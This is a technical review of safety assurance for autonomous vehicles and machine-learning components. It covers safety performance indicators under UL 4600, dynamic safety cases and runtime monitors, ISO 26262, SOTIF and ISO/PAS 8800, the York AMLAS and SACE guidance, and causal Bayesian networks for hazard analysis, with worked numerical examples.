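UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, specifies more precisely what engineers should monitor. It requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), each of which combines a metric with a threshold. A breach of the threshold falsifies a particular claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane (2021) worked out this definition, which the standard now uses, in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. The standard's third edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

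A camera's 1% miss rate for objects is a metric but not yet an SPI if nobody has specified how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate. A carmaker may also set a target for smooth cornering because it matters to passengers. Unless a claim in the safety case depends on it, though, smooth cornering is only a key performance indicator (KPI), which managers use to track a product's quality. An SPI's value must also be measured, not calculated from theory.

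For the pedestrian detector, an SPI could be that the camera misses no more than 7% of pedestrians at 50 metres. The engineers would attach it to a detection claim beneath goal G2. If the camera misses more than 7% on the road, they must treat that claim as false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false when none of its SPIs has crossed its threshold.

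Koopman (2020), in *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*, suggests using redundant sensors to count pedestrians that a car's camera missed. If the car has three kinds of sensor and goes with the majority, software can record how often each one disagrees with the majority. This method does not count pedestrians whom most of the sensors miss.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions and injuries. Leading indicators, such as near misses, traffic violations and unexpected activations of a backup, give warning before a serious loss. In one of Koopman's examples, a car has two redundant computers, and one of them fails every ten minutes. Passengers notice nothing because the other takes over. But if the safety calculation assumed one failure a year, both computers will fail together much sooner than predicted. Ratiu and colleagues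 note that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600. *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, from the British transport laboratory TRL, also recommends using both kinds because traffic safety statistics are not sufficient on their own.

Some SPIs make sense only for a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a particular type per 100 million kilometres. If a fleet has driven 20 million kilometres and incidents occur independently at exactly the budgeted rate, the chance of at least one is about 18%, so a single incident is only weak evidence that the fleet exceeds the budget. The chance of two or more is under 2%, so two incidents would be a good reason to doubt that the fleet meets it.

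According to UL, UL 4600 does not define acceptable levels of risk or pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must therefore choose and justify their own thresholds, and a lenient threshold produces few violations even if the car performs poorly.

### How counts from a runway revise a risk estimate

An SPI violation shows which claim is in doubt but, as Denney and Pai (2024) point out in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, not how much the risk has changed. They show how to calculate that change for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers it along the centreline of the runway. The hazard is straying further from the centreline than the design allows, and the harmful outcome is leaving the side of the runway (an overrun). The example covers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway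 at dusk, in poor visibility and without crosswind.

Denney and Pai use a safety architecture to describe the protection against an overrun. This model links causes, hazards and consequences and shows the barriers between them. The causes include a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the camera cannot see. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when it can no longer be trusted. Another, emergency braking, is for use after the aircraft has strayed. Each cause has a probability, and each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works when needed. Engineers can calculate the probability of an overrun from these values.

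The main concern is practical drift, in which small operational compromises gradually use up the safety margin. For example, to free the runway sooner, operators might keep the neural network engaged for longer after the aircraft begins to stray. If nothing goes wrong, the change looks harmless. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is moving faster than the speed limit.

The safety case includes a safety measurement basis for detecting drift. This basis combines measures, which are directly observable quantities, into metrics, such as the number of times the neural network failed to disengage. An indicator sets a threshold for a metric over a given amount of exposure, for example no more than two failed disengagements in ten taxi operations. Links connect each indicator to the barriers, events, claims and evidence it concerns.

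Suppose perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai represent their knowledge of its integrity by a beta distribution, Beta(24, 8), whose two parameters here are the counts of successes and failures. The mean is 24/32, or 0.75. Operators then relax the barrier, and in the next ten taxi operations it fails four times by the original specification. Bayesian updating is simple in this case, because the new counts are added to the old ones:

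*Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 30/42 ≈ 0.714*

Denney and Pai insist on counting failures against the original specification, because the drift would disappear from the data if operators relaxed the metric along with the barrier. They also raise the probability that the markings are hidden, since the barrier could only have failed when the aircraft needed it. They then calculate how both changes affect the overrun.

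| Quantity | Before deployment | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of perception failover | 0.750 | 0.714 |
| Probability that the markings are hidden | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| Probability of an overrun | 1.60 in 100,000 | 2.39 in 100,000 |

Hidden markings are now 1.33 times as likely as before, and barrier failure is 1.14 times as likely, which gives a combined factor of 1.52. The probability of an overrun rises slightly less, by a factor of 1.49, presumably because the route through controller malfunction has not changed. The official risk category is still "Low", so an engineer who checked only the category would miss the increase. If operators also delay emergency braking and its integrity falls to about 0.96, the probability of an overrun reaches 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the baseline. This violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway.

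The figures are illustrative, and ten operations are very few. The barrier worked in only 60% of them, but a barrier that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing four or more times in ten, and about a 47% chance of failing at least three times and so violating the indicator. On the other hand, the 32 tests date from before operators relaxed the barrier, so including them may hide part of a real decline.

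The example also treats the six other operations inconsistently. The update for the barrier counts them as successful disengagements, which implies that the markings were also hidden in those operations, while the update for the markings counts them as operations with visible markings. Applying either reading to both updates would give a larger increase in risk.

Denney and Pai propose a way to check that the indicators and the argument are consistent. The argument should follow the safety architecture and show that an overrun is acceptably unlikely because its causes have the stated probabilities and the barriers work. One mapping extracts the indicators from an argument, and another builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. If engineers build a skeleton from a set of indicators and then extract the skeleton's indicators, they should get the same set back. If they start by extracting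 the indicators from the full argument and then build a skeleton from them, the full argument must contain all of the skeleton's reasoning and may contain more. For the automated car, a claim that the brakes act within half a second would need an indicator for the delay.

This check is still a mathematical outline, and it does not cover changes to the architecture, such as replacing a barrier. AdvoCATE, NASA's safety-case tool, already has a preliminary version of the measurement basis. It imports data from simulations or sensors and colours each indicator green if it meets its threshold and red if it does not. The prototype uses only the average values in the risk calculation, so it does not measure the uncertainty of the overrun estimate.

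### Deriving monitors from the argument

*Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) derives monitoring requirements from the safety argument, whereas engineers often monitor whatever data they happen to have. For each element of the argument, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy write a challenge claim stating what could contradict it during operation, then name the counter-evidence that would show that the claim is true. For each item of counter-evidence, they decide what to monitor, how to judge it and what value should trigger a response. The following examples come from their argument for an automated vehicle's object detector.

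| Claim | What would contradict it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement. | Worse performance on the road | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in tests by 10%. |
| The test cases are sufficient for the operating context. | Surroundings that differ from those predicted | Camera images fall outside the range of the test images. |
| The test platform represents the real vehicle. | A change to the vehicle | Someone reports a modification, such as a new sensor. |
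| The development process ensures that the detector can meet its requirement. | A change to the detector's software | The vehicle is running a version that nobody has approved. |

A trigger starts an investigation. In this example, the detector did comfortably better in tests than required, so a rate 10% worse than in the tests still meets the requirement. If the engineers find that other sensors are compensating, or that the conditions were so unusual that they are unlikely to recur, they add a rebuttal to the argument. If they have no rebuttal, they must act, for instance by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain places or grounding the fleet.

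The method would not automatically have caught the car's longer braking delay. If the company approved the update to the tracking software, the monitor for unapproved versions would not react. Someone would have to write down a challenge such as "the brakes take longer than half a second to act". But the method lets a reviewer check the claims one by one to see which have no challenge.

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, apply the same technique to the use of SPIs. They write out an argument that a set of SPIs keeps a safety case valid because engineers define the SPIs well, analyse violations in time and respond effectively. They then list eleven challenges to this argument. One is that the analysis may take too long to prevent a loss.

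To find out whether the challenges are true, they propose eight meta-SPIs, which measure how well the other SPIs work. One detects accidents that occurred without a violation of any lower-level SPI. Another detects overload, when an SPI is violated again before the engineers have finished analysing the previous violation. A third shows whether violations continue after the engineers have responded to them. The first can reveal a gap only after an accident. A similar meta-SPI compares SPIs for higher and lower claims, so it may reveal a gap earlier, after a near miss.

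Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated the meta-SPIs, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left evaluating their monitors in operation to future work. More than ten years after dynamic safety cases were originally proposed, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues still describe practical applications as scarce in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (2025).

### Rare harms, quiet periods and missing hazards

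Serious accidents are rare, so operating records contain few of them. One of Denney and Pai's example targets is at most one overrun per million taxi operations. To show this with 95% confidence from operating records alone, an operator would need about three million independent operations without an overrun. The baseline in their worked example misses the target, even after they adjust for how often the example's conditions occur. They acknowledge doubts about calculating the probabilities of rare events and suggest that relative figures, such as the 1.49 above, are a step towards avoiding the problem.

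Leading indicators provide data much faster, but engineers need the safety architecture to estimate the risk of harm from them. If the architecture treats two barriers as independent but fog disables both, the calculated risk will be too low, even if engineers count the indicators carefully.

A period without overruns is therefore weak evidence about the rate of a rare harm. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that overruns happen once per million operations or once per 100,000. The chance of seeing no overruns in 10,000 operations is about 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher one. After such a run, by Bayes' theorem, the engineer's probability for the lower rate should rise only from 50% to 52%. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) also treat the absence of violations as weak evidence.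 Their update rule raises confidence slowly when no violations occur but cuts it immediately after one.

A hazard that nobody modelled is the hardest to monitor, because there is no claim about it to attach an SPI to. A general indicator may not reveal it either. In the earlier example, the detector missed all 20 pedestrians who wore reflective strips, but its overall miss rate was 4.8%, below the 7% threshold.

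Koopman recommends also counting surprises, such as objects that the software classifies with low confidence or whose classification keeps changing. For example, the Uber test vehicle in Tempe repeatedly changed its classification of the woman it killed. Engineers must then find out whether each surprise comes from an ordinary software fault or from something missing in their description of the world. If surprises occur every hour during testing, they will probably occur about as often after deployment.

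Habli argues that accidents are rarely total surprises, because warning signs usually exist but are hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod, nearly two years before the loss of XV230, was one such warning.

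## 2017–2024: why machine learning broke the chain from hazard to requirement to test

Engineers can recognise a warning sign more easily if they have written down how the system should behave. For conventional software, they usually have a specification of what each part of the program must do, and they test the program against it. A machine-learned component has no such specification, only training examples. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how this affects the car industry's main safety standard, which covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems.

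### Five principles for conventional software

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2013) sets out what the software standards for aircraft, railways, cars and general industry have in common. It lists four principles and a further one that applies to all of them, hence the name "4+1":

- Principle 1: engineers define safety requirements for each way the software can contribute to a hazard.
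- Principle 2: they preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.
- Principle 3: the software satisfies the requirements.
- Principle 4: engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the software's own design or coding errors introduce.
- Principle 4+1: the more the software contributes to risk, the more confidence engineers need in the other four.

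Burton and colleagues (2025) ask how AI-based autonomy could reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. Each of the five principles is hard to apply to a learned component.

Principle 1 requires engineers to identify specific failures. For example, some infusion pumps read one keystroke as several and delivered 100 millilitres an hour instead of 10. An engineer can name that failure and write a requirement to prevent it. But a pedestrian detector fails by giving wrong answers for some images, which nobody can list in advance. Salay and colleagues also point to hazards in which nothing fails, such as when a driver trusts the steering assistance so much that she stops watching the road. ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a result of malfunctioning behaviour, so it does not cover this case.

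Hawkins and colleagues illustrate Principle 2 with the 1993 crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw. Thrust reversers and wing spoilers must not deploy in the air. The software therefore allowed them to deploy only when each main landing gear carried more than 12 tons or, for the spoilers only, when the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. The aircraft landed in heavy rain while banked to one side, so only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid on the water without spinning fast enough. The software kept the reversers and spoilers shut, as its detailed requirements specified, and two of the 70 people on board died. Investigators could identify the two conditions that failed to preserve the original intent, but a neural network contains no such conditions because training pictures take the place of the detailed requirements.

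A learned component can satisfy a requirement (Principle 3) only at some error rate, so engineers have to assume that it will sometimes fail. Many of the usual checks do not help. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 lists for individual software units did not apply to machine learning at all. One of these is a rule against using the same variable name for different purposes, which has no meaning for a neural network.

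Principle 4 depends on reading the design. In 2005 a Boeing 777 flying from Perth gave its pilots false warnings after an accelerometer failed. Another accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software had ignored it since. But restarting the software cleared the record of that fault, so the software started using the broken accelerometer again. Someone could have found this flaw by tracing the restart logic in the design. Nobody can trace a neural network's logic in the same way. Retraining a network, even on the same pictures, may also change its internal structure, so an analysis of the old network may not hold for the new one.

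The remaining principle is that confidence should be in proportion to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, a separate hard-wired system can shut down the reactor if the computerised one fails, so the computerised one needs less evidence. Salay and colleagues recommend similar redundancy for high-risk learned components, such as pedestrian recognisers that use different models and training sets, because more training data alone is unlikely to reduce the errors enough. This helps only if the recognisers fail on different people, and two networks trained without examples of reflective clothing may both miss the same road worker.

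### The semantic gap

Much of this trouble comes from the semantic gap, which Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mind the Gaps* as the difference between what designers intend a system to do and the explicit specification they build it from. They trace the gap to three causes: an environment too varied and changeable to describe in full, a system that is itself complex and unpredictable, and the transfer to the system of decisions that used to need human judgement.

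Most people would apply the instruction "stop for pedestrians" to someone in a wheelchair, a child on an adult's shoulders and a man lying in the road, but not to a person on an advertising poster. A designer could add each of these cases to the specification and still leave others out. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules can only partly capture such everyday categories and that people also need examples. This is why machine learning suits the task. Engineers can still write partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can reject any detection that is.

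With machine learning, developers no longer have to write the definition, but they must still show that the network learned the intended one. *Mind the Gaps* gives the example of a network that assigns an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, the network assigns 26% to pedestrian and 67% to road sign.

Designers can narrow the gap by requiring less of the system. They might restrict the car to mapped streets or certain weather, or use the learned component only for a limited task and check its output with other sensors. The car then becomes less useful or more expensive.

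### Hazards that arise without a fault

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. These arise when every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the situation. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

The standard distinguishes two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification means that the engineers asked for the wrong thing or left something out. For example, the design of the Uber test vehicle in Tempe made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A performance insufficiency means that a component falls short of its specification, as when a detector misses people in rain although its requirements cover rain.

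Either shortcoming can stay harmless for years until a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the weakness, turns it into hazardous behaviour. For a detector that cannot recognise people wearing reflective strips, the triggering condition is a road worker at night. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the rest of the scene, such as the car's speed and whether the worker can get out of the way.

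ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian in dark clothes uses a lit crossing, and tests show that the car stops. | A road worker wears reflective strips, and tests show that the detector misses her. |
| Unknown | A person crosses in a carnival costume. Nobody tested this, but the car would stop. | The car would fail in a situation that nobody has considered. The reflective strips belonged here before the tests. |

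The work consists of finding unknown hazardous scenarios and then making the known ones safe. ISO lists several ways to make them safe. Engineers can modify the system (for instance, by adding a radar), restrict its use (for instance, by keeping it away from road works), or have it hand control to a human, if there is one. After a change, they update the specification and repeat the analysis.

The unknown hazardous scenarios are the hardest to deal with, because nobody can count scenarios they have not thought of. Their number can also grow after the car goes on sale, as new vehicles appear on the streets and people change how they behave around automated cars. The traditional way to find these scenarios is to drive a long distance and see what happens. Researchers have since proposed using causal models of the environment to search for them.

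### How far a car would have to drive

Suppose the benchmark is one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. If collisions happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is:

*P(no collision) = exp(−n / 3.85 million)*

To support the claim that the car is at least this safe with 95% confidence, the distance must be so long that a car exactly at the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a collision. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives:

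*n = 3.85 million × ln 20 ≈ 11.5 million km*

A fleet of 100 cars averaging 30 km/h day and night would need about 160 days to cover 11.5 million kilometres. A single collision would raise the required distance to about 18.3 million kilometres. Even a car with half the benchmark collision rate has only about a 22% chance of covering 11.5 million kilometres without a collision.

The result also applies only to the car the company tested, on the kinds of road where it drove. After a significant change, such as a retrained detector, the engineers would have to start again unless they could argue that the old kilometres still count. A company that retrained every month would need more than 500 cars driving around the clock to finish each test before the next retraining. Simulation is cheaper, but it covers only the conditions that someone thought to include.

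Engineers can reduce the burden by testing the component against its own target. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, start with a structured search for hazards and use fault trees to divide the system's safety target among its parts. For a learned classifier, they then estimate the probability that it gets a random input wrong. The estimate weights each region of possible inputs by how often the system will meet it:

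*probability of error = Σ (share of inputs in region i) × (error rate in region i)*

These shares make up the operational profile, and the estimate depends heavily on them. The detector in the earlier example missed everyone in reflective strips but only about 4% of other people. On a stretch of road works where half the people wear strips, it would miss about 52% of people. The method needs far fewer kilometres than a whole-car trial, but its estimate is only as accurate as the profile, and it leaves out any region that nobody thought of.

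### AMLAS, SACE and ISO/PAS 8800

The University of York responded by keeping the established safety process and adding to it. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues write that autonomy does not subvert that process, but that engineers need extra methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

AMLAS, the University of York's guidance, covers the learned component in six stages. Engineers first define the component's role and the system requirements it must help to meet. They then turn these into requirements for the network, assemble the data, train the network, verify it with separate data and install it in the system. Each stage has a template for the matching part of the safety argument, so engineers build the argument as they develop the component.

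AMLAS assumes that someone has already derived the right system requirements. York's companion guidance, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), published in 2022, covers that work. It has eight stages:

1. Describe the operating context.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios in it.
3. Define how the system will operate safely there.
4. Derive the safety requirements.
5. Show that the design preserves them.
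6. Manage hazardous failures.
7. Plan for the system leaving its intended context.
8. Verify the result.

The failure to consider jaywalking in Tempe belongs to the first two stages, so improving the detector could not have corrected it. Engineers who follow a list of stages may still overlook jaywalkers, but the list tells a reviewer which document to check for them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends the two older standards to AI. Manufacturers must build a safety argument for each project, rather than follow a fixed set of techniques as in ISO 26262. The consultancy Critical Systems Labs quotes the standard's reason: "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level.

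The engineers work in rounds, each time analysing the errors, proposing causes and testing countermeasures. If the pedestrian detector misses people in heavy rain at dusk, the training set may contain too few such pictures, or drops on the lens may blur the image. The engineers add rainy pictures, retrain the network and test it again. If it still misses people, they address the lens, perhaps with a wiper or software that rejects blurred images. They also repeat the tests that the old network passed, since retraining may have made it worse in other conditions. If the network meets its requirements only in some conditions, they must report this limit to the people designing the rest of the car.

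Safety analysis also covers the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) follows ISO/PAS 8800 in applying it to how developers collect, label, select and maintain images, so that a gap in the data counts as a possible cause of a hazard.

As of December 2026, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in use and under revision. ISO began studying a working draft of the second edition of ISO 21448 in July. It decided in February to revise ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification", which is a step short of a full International Standard. In October it registered the first two parts of a full standard to follow ISO/PAS 8800, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and Part 2 covers general requirements. Later parts could cover particular methods such as machine learning. DIN's project list also includes a separate report, *Application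 of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which was begun in June. AMLAS and SACE are university guidance, not standards.

There is less guidance outside the car industry. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027 and requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these bodies do not yet have an agreed, systematic way to make the assessment. The paper proposes a safety argument for them to use and borrows much of its life cycle from the automotive standards, including the step in which triggering conditions found in testing go back to the designers. It does not test the proposal on a machine.

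### One set of requirements, from the road to the training pictures

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows stop-sign detection through the whole chain. The paper is a worked example for the British standards body BSI and does not document a production car. The vehicle-level analysis sets a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, and the other requirements follow from that limit.

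| Level | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Component | Detect stop signs on the car's path in 95% of frames when they are within 80 metres. |
| Component | Avoid reporting a sign that isn't there, in more than 99% of frames. |
| Component | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. |
| Network | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. |
| Network | Keep that score across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. |
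| Data | Include pictures of every viable combination of those conditions. |
| Test | The chosen network keeps its score up to a haze level of 0.5. |

The component requirements depend on the rest of the car. With the half-second delay and wet-road braking used earlier, 80 metres is enough to stop from about 73 km/h. At 30 frames a second, even a 1% rate of false reports would produce about 18 false stop signs a minute, so the decision software must wait for several frames to agree before it brakes.

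The step from the component to the network is weaker, because the network can meet its own requirement while the component fails the one above it. Mean average precision combines recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its reports that are correct, and also reflects how closely the boxes fit. Hawkins notes that engineers must justify the choice of 0.90. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, places them perfectly and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90 but misses the component's 95% target.

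The data requirement is demanding too. The listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, so one picture of each of the 43 sign classes in each combination would take 74,304 pictures. The dataset has roughly 52,000, although some combinations cannot occur. The pictures come from Germany and the car is for British roads, so the developers remove signs that Britain does not use. They have too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic pictures, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog.

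People who took no part in the development then assemble the final test data, including extra pictures of hard cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until the haze added to the pictures reaches 0.5, which is a setting in image-processing software. Before the car can slow down or stop in fog too thick for its detector, someone has to work out what visibility on a real road corresponds to 0.5. They can't work this out by testing the network on more hazy pictures.

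## 2020–2026: causal models of the environment and their use in hazard analysis

To relate a haze setting in image software to fog on a real road, engineers need a description of how fog, light and distance affect what reaches the camera. A list of permitted weather conditions does not contain that information. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed descriptions of the environment that include such effects, so that engineers can use them in calculations.

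### Lists of conditions and combinations of conditions

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard, gives carmakers a common vocabulary for the operational design domain (ODD). It sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). OpenODD, a format from the car-industry standards body ASAM, lets software read ODD descriptions. *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* argues that makers must define the ODD before they can establish what an automated driving system can and cannot do.

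A program can use a list of parameters and their ranges to check whether driving at 45 km/h in moderate rain is inside the operational design domain (ODD), but not to work out how the rain affects the camera or brakes. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call this kind of list the ODD's taxonomy and distinguish it from the ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. For example, the tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed. They consider some of these relationships almost impossible to define in advance, especially those involving the weather.

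*SOCA* (Butz, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the situations a car has to handle. It divides the road into zones according to how the car must behave there. It also uses a Zwicky box, a table that lists the options for each feature of a situation so that engineers can go through the combinations. At a pedestrian crossing, the signal might be red, green or absent, a pedestrian might be absent, waiting or crossing, and the road beyond might be clear or blocked. Engineers specify what the car should do in each of the 18 combinations. In doing so, they may notice that no rule covers a green signal with a traffic jam just beyond the crossing, where the car should wait instead of stopping on the crossing.

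A Zwicky box does not show how often a combination occurs, whether the detector handles it correctly, or the order of events. *Modeling Language for Scenario Development of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Aoki, Tomita and colleagues, 2025) represents the order with a diagram of the positions each car can move through, and uses a logic solver to list every sequence the diagram allows. Two cars that each make two moves can produce six sequences. A third car that also moves twice, independently of the others, would raise the number to 90. The list omits any road user missing from the diagram, such as a cyclist.

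### Bayesian networks and structural causal models

Engineers can include probabilities by using a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Software can use the tables to calculate, for instance, how likely the detector is to miss an object in bright light.

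In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from cause to effect, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not require. A network with an arrow from rain to wet road can describe the same records as one with the arrow reversed, and an engineer can use either to estimate the chance of rain after seeing a wet road. But only the first correctly predicts that hosing down the road will not change the chance of rain.

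A structural causal model describes each variable by an equation:

*X := f(parents of X, noise)*

The parents are the direct causes of X in the model, and the noise stands for every influence the model leaves out. The symbol := means that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, so nobody may rearrange the equation as in ordinary algebra. For a camera-based detector, the equations might be:

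*Weather := noise₁*

*Luminance := f(Weather, noise₂)*

*Detection := g(Luminance, Weather, noise₃)*

Luminance here is the amount of light coming from an object. The intervention *do(Luminance = high)* replaces the second equation with *Luminance := high* and leaves the other two unchanged. In a diagram, this removes the arrow from weather to luminance.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question that such models help to answer.

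| Question about the detector | Kind of question | Model that usually suffices |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it miss objects that happen to be bright? | Association | Bayesian network |
| How often would it miss objects if we made them all bright? | Intervention | Causal Bayesian network |
| Would it have found the person it missed last night if the street lights had been on? | Counterfactual | Structural causal model |

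Test reports usually describe associations, but designers need to know the effects of interventions, because a design change is an intervention. Accident investigators often need counterfactuals.

### A safety measure chosen from a correlation

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show how an engineer can make a detector worse by mistaking an association for a causal effect. Their example uses constructed data rather than measurements from a real detector.

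In their example, 60% of the driving takes place in sun, 30% in rain and 10% in snow. Objects are usually brighter in the sun. The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall, and its miss rate depends on both weather and luminance:

| Luminance | Sun | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Medium | 3.5% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| High | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.5% |

In every kind of weather, the detector does best on objects with medium luminance. But if an engineer ignores the weather and compares only the totals, high luminance looks better, with about 4.8% of objects missed against 5.3% for medium luminance. This is because about 82% of the high-luminance objects were in the sun, where the detector does well anyway. The weather is a confounder, meaning a common cause of both luminance and missed detections.

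Conditioning on high luminance means selecting the objects that happened to be bright, along with the weather in which they usually occur:

*P(miss | high) = Σ P(miss | high, weather) × P(weather | high) ≈ 4.8%*

Intervening means making every object bright while leaving the weather as it is:

*P(miss | do(high)) = Σ P(miss | high, weather) × P(weather) ≈ 5.9%*

The two formulas differ only in the last factor. Setting all objects to medium luminance gives a miss rate of 5.1%, the lowest of the three options.

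Gansch and colleagues then consider a safety measure that adjusts the brightness of camera images before they reach the detector. An engineer guided by the correlation would shift images towards high brightness, which would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, or about 160 more misses per 100,000 objects. An engineer guided by the causal effect would shift them towards medium brightness, which would lower the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.39%, or about 110 fewer misses per 100,000 objects.

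Splitting the results by weather would have avoided the mistake here without special notation. The causal graph helps identify which variables to split by, since splitting by a consequence of detection, such as whether the car braked, can create a misleading pattern. The calculation also assumes that brightening a picture in software has the same effect as more light on the object. A brightened picture of a dark object may be grainy, so the engineers would still have to test the measure.

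### Fault trees and causal networks

A fault tree also describes causes, but under stricter assumptions. Each event at the bottom of the tree either happens or does not, and the usual calculation treats these events as independent. Independence is a better assumption for a circuit whose parts fail separately than for a road, where dense traffic, hidden pedestrians and short distances tend to occur together.

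Gansch and colleagues compare the two methods on a perception system with two sensors, again using constructed data. Sensor 1 has trouble detecting small objects and objects hidden behind something else. Sensor 2 has trouble detecting distant objects in dense traffic. Software combines the sensors' outputs and usually detects an object if either sensor does.

In the fault tree, 20% of objects are small and 10% are largely hidden, independently of size, so 28% have at least one of these conditions. Without small objects, this share would fall to 10%, and the system would miss 2.8 times fewer objects. Engineers call this ratio the risk reduction worth. For hidden objects it is 1.4, because removing them leaves the 20% that are small.

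The causal network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, since dense traffic hides more objects and small objects are easier to hide. It also allows a variable to have more than two values, such as "largely", "partly" and "none" for occlusion, and allows a sensor to succeed sometimes under bad conditions.

Dense traffic now weakens both sensors. According to the paper's tables, sensor 1 misses about 1.50% of objects and sensor 2 about 1.22%. If these misses were independent, the combined system would miss about 1.76 objects in 10,000. The network gives about 1.86, or 6% more. The error in the total is small in this example, but the choice of method affects the ranking of the triggering conditions much more.

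Birnbaum importance, a standard measure for fault trees, is how much the probability of system failure changes for a given change in the probability of one event. Gansch and colleagues calculate it for both models. They also calculate the relative causal effect, which is the miss rate when engineers impose a condition divided by the miss rate when they prevent it.

| Triggering condition | Birnbaum importance, fault tree (×10⁻⁴) | Birnbaum importance, network (×10⁻⁴) | Relative causal effect, network |
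|---|---|---|---|
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 3.50 |
| Largely hidden object | 3.36 | 4.39 | 2.41 |
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | 7.46 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | 5.36 |

Hidden objects rank third by Birnbaum importance in the tree but first in the network. Gansch and colleagues attribute the rise to confounding. Hidden objects often occur in dense traffic, which also weakens sensor 2, so their score includes some of the misses that traffic causes through sensor 2. Hidden objects rank last by relative causal effect, which removes this confounding. They rank third if engineers compare "largely hidden" with "not hidden at all".

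A hazard analysis that uses a causal graph therefore also needs importance measures with a causal meaning. Birnbaum importance has one in a tree with independent events, but not necessarily in a network with common causes, and Gansch and colleagues advise caution in using it there. They propose a causal version of risk reduction worth. By this measure, a car that never met hidden objects would miss fewer objects by a factor of 1.97, compared with the 2.49 suggested by the correlation.

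The network also shows how a condition affects detection. Dense traffic could cause misses by hiding objects from sensor 1 or by disrupting sensor 2. The second route alone accounts for 82% of the total effect and the first alone for only 2%. The rest arises when both sensors are affected together. An engineer worried about dense traffic should therefore start with sensor 2. Combinations of conditions also matter, since largely hidden objects in dense traffic are about 32 times as likely to be missed as unhidden objects in light traffic.

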